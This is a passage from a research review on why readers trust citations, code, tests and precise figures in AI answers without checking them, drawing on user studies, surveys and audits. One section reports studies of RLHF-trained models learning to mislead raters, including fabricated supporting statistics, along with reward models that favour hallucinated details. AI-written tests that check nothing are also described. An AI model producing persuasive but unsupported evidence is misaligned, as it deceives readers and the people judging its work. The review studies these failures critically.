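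The other participant, a software engineer who was very comfortable with code, at first doubted a result about flights but became more confident after comparing the explanation and code with the data. So being able to read code isn't enough if the reader checks only whether the steps fit together.

Code that participants couldn't fully follow made several of them less confident, and two of them preferred the plain-language explanation. However, Gu and colleagues had warned everyone that the assistant could be wrong and had started them on an example with an error, so they were probably more suspicious than ordinary users. The study also had no group without code, so it can't show how much the code changed anyone's trust.

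### Comments and clean runs

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 people with JavaScript experience to solve a programming problem, then gave them a GPT-4 solution to help them improve their own. Only some of these solutions had comments, the notes that explain code to human readers. Participants whose solution had comments submitted code that was more like the AI's, not counting any comments they had copied (β = 0.336, p = 0.027). Experience made no significant difference to the effect. The paper calls the whole model significant but prints its p-value as 0.46. This looks like a misprint, because the test statistic corresponds to about 0.046.

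All of the AI's solutions were correct, so adopting them was never overreliance. Comments also help people understand code, and understanding code is a good reason to use it. GPT-4 wrote the versions with and without comments from different instructions, so the code itself may have differed too. An earlier result by Börstler and Paech, which Li and colleagues cite, comes closer to showing an effect from the mere presence of comments. They found that comments made code seem more readable whether the comments were good or bad, though code that seems readable doesn't necessarily seem correct.

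*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which did use incorrect code. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept changes to code. The developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was more complex, perhaps because complex code looks more expert or because it is harder to check. Labelling a change as the work of a human or an AI had no detectable effect.

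For many people, code that runs is good enough. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 researchers' accounts of a time they had used AI for programming. Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code to check it, 19.4% mentioned reading it, and 2.8% mentioned a set of automated tests. Running the code is a fair check when the aim is to get rid of an error message, but it can't detect a percentage of the wrong group, such as Gemini's 31.30%, which came from code that ran without errors.

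The researchers' confidence in their ability to judge the AI's output was not reliably related to how they had checked it. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (r = 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (r = 0.30). Those with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while the rest tended to trust themselves more. These correlations are based on the researchers' recollections, and they may have checked the output in ways they didn't mention.

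### Passing tests

Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. A passing test should be better evidence than a tidy comment, but when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, that depends on what the tests check. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which AI agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of the tests only displayed what the code did, without checking it against a right answer. The presence of tests therefore gave readers almost no information about whether the code worked.

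*Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared about 180,000 test files written by AI agents with about 25,000 written by humans. In the AI's tests, 11.58% of the checks were ambiguous or impossible to classify, compared with 1.46% in the human tests. But the AI's tests covered a wider variety of unusual inputs. The study analysed the text of the tests without running them, so these figures don't measure how many bugs the tests catch.

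Professional developers say they are wary of relying on passing tests when they review AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing proposed changes to software. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves gave them enough evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones, and they relied less on how much of the code the tests covered. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers about changes that had already passed automated checks. For all eight types of change, developers who were less willing to accept the AI's version without further explanation outnumbered those who were more willing. The researchers treat the gaps as upper limits because the survey always asked about the human version first and its question about AI asked specifically for a human's explanation.

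Reviewers' behavior over time may differ from their survey answers. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, while their approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, or stopped looking closely.

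Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that it was secure. Unlike reviewers, they had helped write the code, so their confidence may have come from that rather than from how the code looked.

### Irrelevant code against no code

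The missing experiment would show readers the same claim with no code, with code that runs but calculates something else, and with code that supports the claim. If the claim were about which age group buys most, the irrelevant code could count visits by country.

The closest test comes from the wrong statements in Law and colleagues' second experiment, which were shown with code that didn't support them. Showing the code lowered the statements' rating from 1.63 to 0.03, a presence effect of about −1.6. Readers took the bad code as a warning. But the code for two of those statements printed a figure that plainly contradicted the sentence, and participants had been asked to judge accuracy from what was on the screen. Irrelevant code wouldn't contradict the sentence in this way, and most chatbot users aren't looking for errors.

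The experiment would also need versions with and without printed output, and enough non-programmers to analyse separately. If irrelevant code works like the meaningless equation in Eriksson's study, it should impress mainly people who can't read it. Research on people who can read code is still at an early stage. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) is a preregistered plan for interviews on the subject.

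## Why do readers accept the signs of rigor instead of checking?

Checking an answer often takes a reader more time than it saves. Trusting signs of rigor was also a reasonable habit when those signs were hard to fake. Psychologists and philosophers also point to mental shortcuts, people's assumption that speakers mean to help, and the nature of trust itself. These explanations overlap, and none of the experiments described here tests them against each other. The habit also lasts because readers seldom find out which answers were wrong, and because developers train AI systems partly on readers' approval.

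### What a check costs and what it returns

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong answer would cost the reader $40. A check that catches 80% of errors then saves, on average,

0.05 × $40 × 0.80 = $1.60

If a check takes four minutes and the reader values their time at $30 an hour, checking costs $2. With a 4% chance that the check catches a mistake, skipping it is the better choice unless the mistake would cost more than $50. If the mistake would cost $400, the same check saves $16 on average, before subtracting the $2.

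A citation can change this calculation by making the check quicker, since it tells the reader where to look, and by making the check seem less necessary. Suppose a citation lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of error from 5% to 2%, and the check takes four minutes either way. The smallest loss that justifies checking then rises from $50 to $125. A reader with $80 at stake would check the answer without a citation but accept it with one, even if the citation was invalid.

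If readers weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, they should check more when mistakes are likely or serious, and less when checking is slow. People's accounts of their own habits partly fit this. *When Should I Trust This?* reports a survey in which 58.5% of respondents said they verified AI answers to confirm the facts for themselves, 52.2% did so before passing information on, and 38.9% did so when the subject was high-stakes. Respondents were ambivalent about the time checking takes, and they didn't check consistently.

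Checking is also harder for some readers than others. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the work people do to make AI usable, lists poor internet connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a shortage of local reference sources as obstacles. Readers who can't get past a paywall still see the reference, so it reassures them even though they can't check it.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that each reader who checks an argument has to repeat the work of checking, while the author has to set it out clearly only once. If 1,000 readers each spend four minutes finding the relevant passage in a source, they spend about 67 hours in total. An author who quoted the passage and cut the check to one minute would save them 50 of those hours.

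People do seem to react to bad citations that they can spot at a glance. Hou and colleagues analysed 169 comparisons in which annotators who had or were studying for PhDs chose between two answers to a scientific question. In a few answers, the citations didn't match the reference list. Each additional standard deviation of these mismatches was associated with a 10-point lower chance of being chosen. A reader can see in a second that source 7 is missing from the list, but has to read a source to find out whether it supports the sentence.

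Hovering over a link takes little time, but participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues did it for fewer than one answer in ten. However, they had nothing to lose if an answer was wrong. If people weigh the effort of checking against the harm a wrong answer could do them, they have no reason to check when nothing is at stake. Such experiments may therefore show less checking than people do when an answer matters to them.

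### When signs were harder to fake

Economists call a visible feature a signal if it reveals a hidden quality. In Michael Spence's well-known example, a degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get one. If everyone could get a degree with equal ease, the employer would learn nothing from it.

A writer who has read a study can cite it in a minute, while one who hasn't must find a suitable study or invent one, and risks embarrassment if a reader checks the citation. A chatbot can invent a reference about as easily as it can give a real one, and a single bad citation does its developer little harm.

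The diagnostic value of a sign is how much it changes the probability that a claim is true. Suppose 80 of every 100 claims from some source are true, and citations accompany 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Then 72 true claims and 6 false ones have citations, so seeing a citation should raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 80% to 72/78, or 92%. Now suppose citations accompany 95% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. Then 76 true claims and 18 false ones have citations, so seeing one should raise the reader's confidence only to 76/94, or 81%.

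| | True claims with a citation | False claims with a citation | Belief after seeing a citation | Belief after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations hard to fake | 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| Citations easy to fake | 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |

When a source cites nearly everything, a missing citation is more informative than a present one. A reader who formed their habits under the conditions in the first row and keeps them under the conditions in the second will be 11 points too confident in every cited claim, and will check too little. They would think the four-minute check above worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than about $33, when it is worthwhile above about $13.

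Audits of AI citations measure how often citations are valid, but this calculation requires the rates at which citations accompany true claims and false ones. In the audit of web-searching chatbots described earlier, 30.6% of citations distorted their sources, so at most about 69% can have supported their claims. *BizSage* (2026), which presents an AI system for business research, audited the references of competing systems. About 40% of the real publications cited by one of them, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. That audit checked whether sources were on topic, a lower standard than supporting the claim, and the auditors had built a rival system.

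Whether an AI system adds a citation may depend on the type of sentence. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) tested language models on sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed". All but one of the models judged these to need a citation more often than people did, and two did so over 25% more often. The researchers attribute this to the models' training data. If chatbots add citations wherever such sentences usually have them, a citation is weak evidence that the system found any support.

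If the signalling explanation is right, readers should respond less to a sign they think was easy to produce. This fits the finding that an exact average from a computer program influenced people no more than a round one. Brain images fit less well. A scan costs far more to produce than a sentence about the brain, yet the sentences made explanations more satisfying and the images mostly had no effect. Citations should also lose influence as people get used to chatbots that cite everything. Repeating the two main experiments on citations, which date from spring 2024, could test this.

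### Why readers don't learn that a sign is empty

Readers have to find out which of a source's claims are false before they can see that it attaches citations to false claims as readily as to true ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to discount a bad AI adviser, with and without information about which of its claims were false.

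In the first three experiments, students at an American university answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, the wrong answer every time or, in some groups, each half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

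The third experiment is the best test because the researchers randomly chose which students learned the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth conversation, they also chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who gave in abandoned a correct answer. The table shows how often that happened among the 203 students who had full conversations.

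| | Chatbot right in the first four conversations | Chatbot wrong in the first four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers became much warier of the chatbot that had been wrong. Among the 97 students who didn't learn them, it was still persuasive 48% of the time, 10 points more than the chatbot that had been right. That gap isn't good evidence that people prefer a bad adviser, because it isn't significant (p = 0.35) and its margin of error is about 20 points either way. The second experiment gave no feedback and ended on the question each student was least sure of. In that experiment, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of students, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90%.

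In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the chatbot changed the minds of students without feedback 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But resisting some false claims didn't make these students more sceptical of the chatbot afterwards. Something similar may have happened in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where people who had checked a citation did not rate the chatbot's later answers significantly lower.

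Trust in the chatbot started high and only feedback about errors lowered it, although Jones and colleagues had expected trust to grow with a good record. In their fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, the chatbot changed people's minds in 83% of first conversations where they disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers.

None of these experiments varied citations, code or exact figures, so applying their results to signs of rigor is an inference. The participants also earned nothing extra for being right, and they had only five short conversations, much less experience than a regular user has. But regular use doesn't necessarily bring feedback. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the consequences of bad financial or dietary advice can take years to appear.

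### Mental shortcuts

According to the elaboration likelihood model of persuasion, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people who are able and motivated to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely more on simple cues, such as how expert the speaker seems. Researchers who study online information describe similar rules of thumb, called credibility heuristics, such as trusting a site because its name is familiar.

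Both ideas predict that an invalid sign will raise trust most among readers who know or care little about the subject, and that whether a sign is valid will matter most to everyone else. The experiments on irrelevant neuroscience and the meaningless equation fit this prediction, since these additions impressed mainly people from outside the field.

Preference votes are consistent with this too. Visitors to *Search Arena* tended to vote for answers with more citations. Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a similar project where 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions and could look at the sources. An answer's chance of winning was 3.5 points lower for each standard deviation increase in citations, but 1.8 points higher with a greater variety of sources. Hou and colleagues adjusted for length and content more thoroughly than *Search Arena* did, which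 could explain some of the contrast. They caution that experts can be lazy judges of citations.

Jones and colleagues' data give the shortcut explanation mixed support. Across the first three experiments, students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale. Knowledge of the particular question also helped. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the chatbot was about as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. But people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade.

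Based on the model, the researchers also expected that an unreliable chatbot would make students think harder and so get better at telling true claims from false ones. This didn't happen, and by one measure the difference between the always-wrong and always-right chatbots was significant in the opposite direction.

Mathematics appeared in 39% of all the conversations but did not predict whether the chatbot would succeed, which fits poorly with the idea that rigorous-looking arguments work as cues. Appeals to authority were associated with failure, but not once the analysis included the other tactics. Flattery was the only tactic that predicted success in every analysis. Because the chatbot chose its own tactics, these are only correlations, but they suggest that not every sign of rigor persuades people in a conversation.

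### Assuming that the speaker means to help

Grice's idea that listeners expect speakers to be helpful and honest explains the appeal of irrelevant evidence as well as exact figures. A cooperative speaker wouldn't mention brain scans or cite a study unless it had some bearing on the point, so listeners who can't see the connection may assume they have missed it. On this view, a reader who accepts an irrelevant citation has reasoned sensibly from the false assumption that whoever or whatever included it was being cooperative.

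The anthropologist Dan Sperber described a "guru effect," in which readers who already respect a writer and can't understand a passage may conclude that it must be profound, and respect the writer more as a result. A formula or a block of code could have the same effect on someone who can't read it.

If readers accept signs of rigor because they trust the speaker, those signs should have less influence when people doubt the speaker or see no speaker. Zhang and Schwarz's experiments broadly support this, since the effect of precise figures weakened in both cases. The guru effect also predicts that people will be most impressed by what they can't follow. The results for the meaningless equation fit this prediction, but the results for technical brain terms don't. Some analysts in Gu and colleagues' study also became less confident when they couldn't follow the code, which doesn't fit either.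 However, they had received a warning, which may have removed the respect for the speaker that the guru effect requires.

Even when people know that an adviser is wrong, they may not know whether its errors are honest or meant to mislead. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students saw the chatbot get four answers in a row wrong. They rated it almost equally likely that the chatbot had made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

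### Trust as not keeping watch

Baier held that trusting someone means not keeping watch over them. If so, the chance to check can reassure readers who never use it, much as an open kitchen may reassure diners who never look in.

This fits the low hover rates, because citations raised trust even though most readers never saw where they led. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, cites earlier work in which people who trusted automation more scrutinized AI answers less, and people with little trust rejected correct information.

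Supporting material can also raise trust in a system without being especially trusted itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers using the full source document, a few retrieved passages, or an explanation written by a language model. They trusted the explanation no more than the other two, but those who saw it trusted the AI that had written the answers more. The researchers suggest that people accepted more answers when they had an explanation and so concluded that the AI was accurate. People also relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation for answers that combined several pieces of information.

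But people can fail to check for reasons other than trust. Students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment rated the always-wrong chatbot 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it persuaded 61% of them in the final conversation, when they were unsure of the answer and had little else to go on.

One way to test Baier's idea would be to show some readers citations they can't open and others working links. If the chance to check reassures people, the citations they can't open should raise trust less. If readers respond only to the look of a citation, both kinds should raise trust equally.

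### What approval teaches the system

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use preference votes to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well on it. If raters favour signs of rigor without checking them, the chatbot will learn to produce those signs whether or not they are valid.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 to judge each program. After training, people approved more of the output, but the output was hardly more correct. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs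 they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer with fabricated statistics, and the evaluator replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

The training had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the texts the questions were about. The language model saw texts cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from them, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

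When Chandna and colleagues provided the full texts and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they argue that the 2024 experiment shows little about how strong the effect is in normal training.

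The flaw does make the experiment a fair model of raters who never open a citation. Much like a reward model that never saw the text, they can judge only whether the support sounds plausible. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to what happens with citations than to RLHF in general.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines reward models' tendency to favour longer answers, lists and unnecessary jargon, and suggests that they may treat jargon as a stand-in for quality because it appears in answers that people preferred. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), even the best reward models have biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists a preference for hallucinated supporting details among the known biases, citing Wang and colleagues. It also describes a different kind of training, in which a system earns points from a checklist. Criteria that reward including something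 carried 90.2% of the weight, and answers that met more of them tended to be longer.

The evidence on citations is about how judges vote. A reward model based on *Search Arena* votes would probably learn to value citations whether or not they were relevant, while one based on the researchers' votes in SciArena would learn to prefer fewer citations from more varied sources.

Developers also use language models as judges. Hou and colleagues tested four of them on the same comparisons, without giving them a way to open the sources. In SciArena, a greater variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with these judges, compared with 1.8 points when researchers judged. On the smaller set of comparisons, the language models penalised mismatched reference lists less than the human annotators had.

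Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists. Scrambling the titles or changing the years made all four judges less likely to prefer an answer, by between 6 and 20 points, but plausible wrong years in the past hurt an answer more than impossible years in the future. The change most like the invalid citations that readers meet had the smallest effect. Swapping the links between references, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges.

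None of this work shows that training on such judgments makes a chatbot produce more invalid citations. That would require comparing a chatbot's citations before and after training on ratings from people who don't check them. The closest study, by Wen and colleagues, looked at fabricated evidence and had a flawed setup.

Developers can instead reward support directly. *DR Tulu* (2025), an AI system that writes long research answers, learned from a citation reward with two parts. One is the share of cited sources that exist in the system's store of retrieved text. The other has a language model judge, for each claim, how fully the cited text supports it (1, 0.5 or 0) and whether the text is relevant (1 or 0). It then combines the two scores into their harmonic mean:

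F1 = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance)

A relevant source scores 1 if it fully supports the claim, about 0.67 if it partly supports it, and 0 if it doesn't support it. A decorative citation therefore adds nothing to this part of the reward, although a real but useless source still counts towards the first part. The reward is also only as reliable as the language model that judges support.

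### When it is reasonable to rely on a sign

Relying on a sign of rigor makes sense when it accompanies true claims much more often than false ones, or when checking would be more trouble than a mistake. It can also make sense when no result of the check would change what the reader does. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of a chatbot's citations are valid, and that a claim is 95% likely to be true if its citation is valid and 60% likely if it isn't. Before opening the link, the reader should be 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5% sure of the claim. Someone choosing a film will act on any claim that is more likely true than false, so they would do the same whatever they found. Someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine may need to be 90% sure, so they would act on the claim only if they opened the link and found the citation valid.

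Checking citations also shows a reader how reliable the source is, which the simple cost calculation leaves out. A reader who opens ten of a chatbot's citations spends about 40 minutes, or $20 at the rate used above. If three turn out to be invalid, the true share of invalid citations could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. That estimate is rough, but it rules out the citations being almost always sound. Spread over the next 200 answers, the $20 comes to 10 cents an answer. The benefit depends on the reader applying what they learned to later answers, which the students without feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not do.

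Readers of a published article can also rely on other readers to check its references. If one reader in a thousand finds a wrong reference and reports it, a correction can help all the others, so it is reasonable for most of them not to look. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, and if that person doesn't check the citation, probably nobody will.

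## How often do readers check, and what does checking change?

People rarely open the sources behind an AI answer. When a page had a Google AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in about 1% of visits. In an experiment that told people they could open the sources, they did so for about a quarter of the answers. When the sources are accurate, people accept fewer wrong answers. But in that experiment, most people who opened a source for a wrong answer still gave the wrong answer.

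### Saying, hovering, clicking and reading

Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* reported reviewing sources more often than asking a chatbot how confident it was. Some also admitted that clicking through to a source can feel like too much effort, so people probably check less often than they report.

Hovering over a source takes almost no effort, and how often people do it depends heavily on the layout. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared several ways of showing a chatbot's sources to 394 participants. People who saw source cards below the answer hovered over them 26.7 times on average, compared with 3.8 times for people who saw a collapsible list. This gap probably overstates the difference in interest, since a cursor can cross a row of cards on its way elsewhere. Most participants never clicked on a source. Participants in *Seeing to Think?* (2026), which also compared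 layouts, likewise hovered far more than they clicked.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students gave most systems more than 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, and satisfaction was high even for systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen.

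Clicks are rarer still in everyday searching. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults. According to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's blog post *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, these people clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports 12,593 searches with a summary, so the 1% represents only about 130 visits. Google doesn't show summaries at random, so some of the gap between 8% and 15% may come from the kinds of question people asked. Unlike the students, these people weren't asked to judge anything.

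Users can also check an answer by questioning the chatbot. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, had a language model label the messages that users sent after 489,283 chatbot answers. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these replies. However, a user who asks "Are you sure?" gets a reply from the same system that made the claim. The records also omit clicks on sources and users who left without replying.

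Most of these answers gave users no link to open. Biswas and Lin's software detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of them, but web addresses in only 1.33%. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false alarms, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% may be too low, because the saved conversations had lost some links.

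| What the researchers recorded | Who took part | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering over a citation | Ding and colleagues' participants, asking their own questions | 9.77% of answers with citations |
| Clicking a reference | Ouyang and Narechania's 12 students, using ChatGPT | About 12% |
| Clicking a source | Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, answering hard questions | 25.8% of answers with sources |
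| Clicking a link in an AI summary | Pew Research Center's 900 adults, searching as usual | 1% of visits |
| Questioning or disputing an answer | Biswas and Lin's chatbot users | 28.7% of replies to checkable claims |

People may check more as they gain experience. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analysed more than 200,000 queries to two tools from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that experienced users engaged more deeply with the cited evidence. But this may be partly because people with little interest in the citations stopped using the tools sooner.

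These rates don't measure whether anyone read a page. The closest evidence is the time Kim and colleagues' participants spent on each question, which averaged 2.11 minutes when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but opened none. One extra minute is enough to find a number on a page, but rarely enough to read an article.

### Right and wrong answers with real sources

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them people agreed with it in the end. One person accepted a wrong answer about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, then opened the sources and found that ChatGPT had used the wrong board size. Participants checked sources in 30 of the 47 cases where ChatGPT supplied any. That rate is much higher than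 in the other studies, perhaps because researchers were watching. In four of those 30 cases, participants still agreed with a wrong answer.

In August 2024, the researchers recruited 308 US adults for the main experiment, whose plan they had registered in advance. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions with the help of a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had chosen 12 questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil.

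Each participant saw one prepared reply per question, four right and four wrong. In each set of four, one reply had an explanation, one had three clickable sources, one had both and one had neither. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The sources were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. Participants could open them but had to agree not to search the web themselves, and they never learned which of Theta's answers were right.

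| What the reply contained | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made people accept both kinds of answer more often. Adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). But the paper doesn't list the 6-point rise among its significant effects, so the evidence that sources increase reliance on right answers is weaker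 than the evidence that they reduce reliance on wrong ones.

The better format depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right half the time, so readers who saw only sources got 52.6% of the questions right, and those who saw sources and an explanation got 51.5%. If readers responded the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. The two formats would be equally good for a system that was right about 57% of the time. However, readers might behave differently with a more reliable system.

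Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Those 45 people accounted for 180 of the 318 answers for which someone opened a source.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those without sources. Part of this difference may be because careful people are both more likely to click and better at answering. People who opened a source still got most of these questions wrong, perhaps because they opened a page that didn't settle the question or skimmed past the part that did.

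Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so readers could have spotted an error without opening anything. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so this compares three questions with the other nine, and people may have found those three easier to doubt for other reasons.

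### Search results beside genuine and invented answers

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 US adults nine questions each, with answers written by language models. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. For a question about swallowing gum, the minor version correctly said that gum passes through the body but added that it can often block the intestines. In the major version, the gum wrapped itself around the organs and caused uncontrollable laughter.

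One group saw only the answers. A second also saw screenshots of Google's top three results for each question. The third had to run a search, starting from a prefilled query, and upload a screenshot of the results. In both search groups, about 91% of the results contained at least one correct answer. Participants rated each answer's accuracy and their confidence in that rating, from 1 to 5.

| Type of answer | Accuracy: no search | Accuracy: results given | Accuracy: own search | Confidence: no search | Confidence: results given | Confidence: own search |
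|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

Both kinds of search significantly lowered the accuracy ratings of hallucinated answers, by 0.24 to 0.38 points. Only people who searched for themselves rated genuine answers higher. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when an AI system uses it to confirm its own answer. But people who searched for themselves could also open the pages, while the others saw only what fitted in a screenshot.

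Minor hallucinations were still hard to catch even with search results, and on average people rated them above the middle of the accuracy scale. A page confirming that gum passes through the body supports most of the answer but may not mention blockages.

Searching made people more confident about genuine answers, especially if they ran the search themselves. For minor hallucinations, confidence did not differ significantly between any of the groups. For major ones, the only significant difference was that people who ran their own search were more confident than those given results. People who enjoy analytical thinking were more confident throughout, but they were better judges only of the major hallucinations.

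### Why bad links can raise trust while real ones expose errors

In the experiments by Nahar and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, the wrong answers usually came with pages that contained the right one, so anyone who read the pages could find the error. A broken link shows a reader only that the citation is bad. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that citations raise trust even when their links are random or broken. Kim and colleagues expect that junk or broken links would not help people rely on answers appropriately and might make a reply look more trustworthy.

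In their own data, people who had sources for a wrong answer but opened none rated its justification 4.87 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.16 for wrong answers without sources. Unopened sources seem to have made wrong answers look better justified, but people didn't accept those answers more often. They accepted 75.8% of them, compared with 80.5% of wrong answers without sources, a gap that could be due to chance. Sources also raised people's confidence in their own final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 for replies without an explanation.

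Whether accurate sources help overall may therefore depend on how many readers open them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unopened source makes readers 3 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer, while opening it makes them 20 points less likely. If a quarter of readers open it, acceptance falls by 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 3 = 2.75 points. If only 1% do, acceptance rises by almost 3 points. A link could therefore reduce acceptance of wrong answers in an experiment where many participants open it, but increase it among the public if few people do.

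### What a reader can find by opening a source

A reader who opens a link can see immediately whether it works, and usually whether the page is on the right subject. Finding out that the page doesn't contain the cited claim takes longer, because the reader has to search the whole page. Noticing that a source supports only a narrower claim is harder still.

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter, published in 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics who had no history of addiction. Other publications have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. Much opioid addiction begins with use at home, but by 2017 Leung and colleagues had found that fewer than 20% of these citations acknowledged that the letter covered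 only hospital patients. A reader who opened the letter would find a sentence that seemed to support the claim, and to see the problem would need to notice the words "in hospitals" and understand why they matter.

Readers can find some faults in a source only by looking at other sources. Later research may have overturned an outdated page, for example, or ten other studies may disagree with the one cited. Searching independently may therefore catch errors that checking an answer's own citations would miss. Nahar and colleagues didn't test sources with these faults.

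### Readers whose job includes checking

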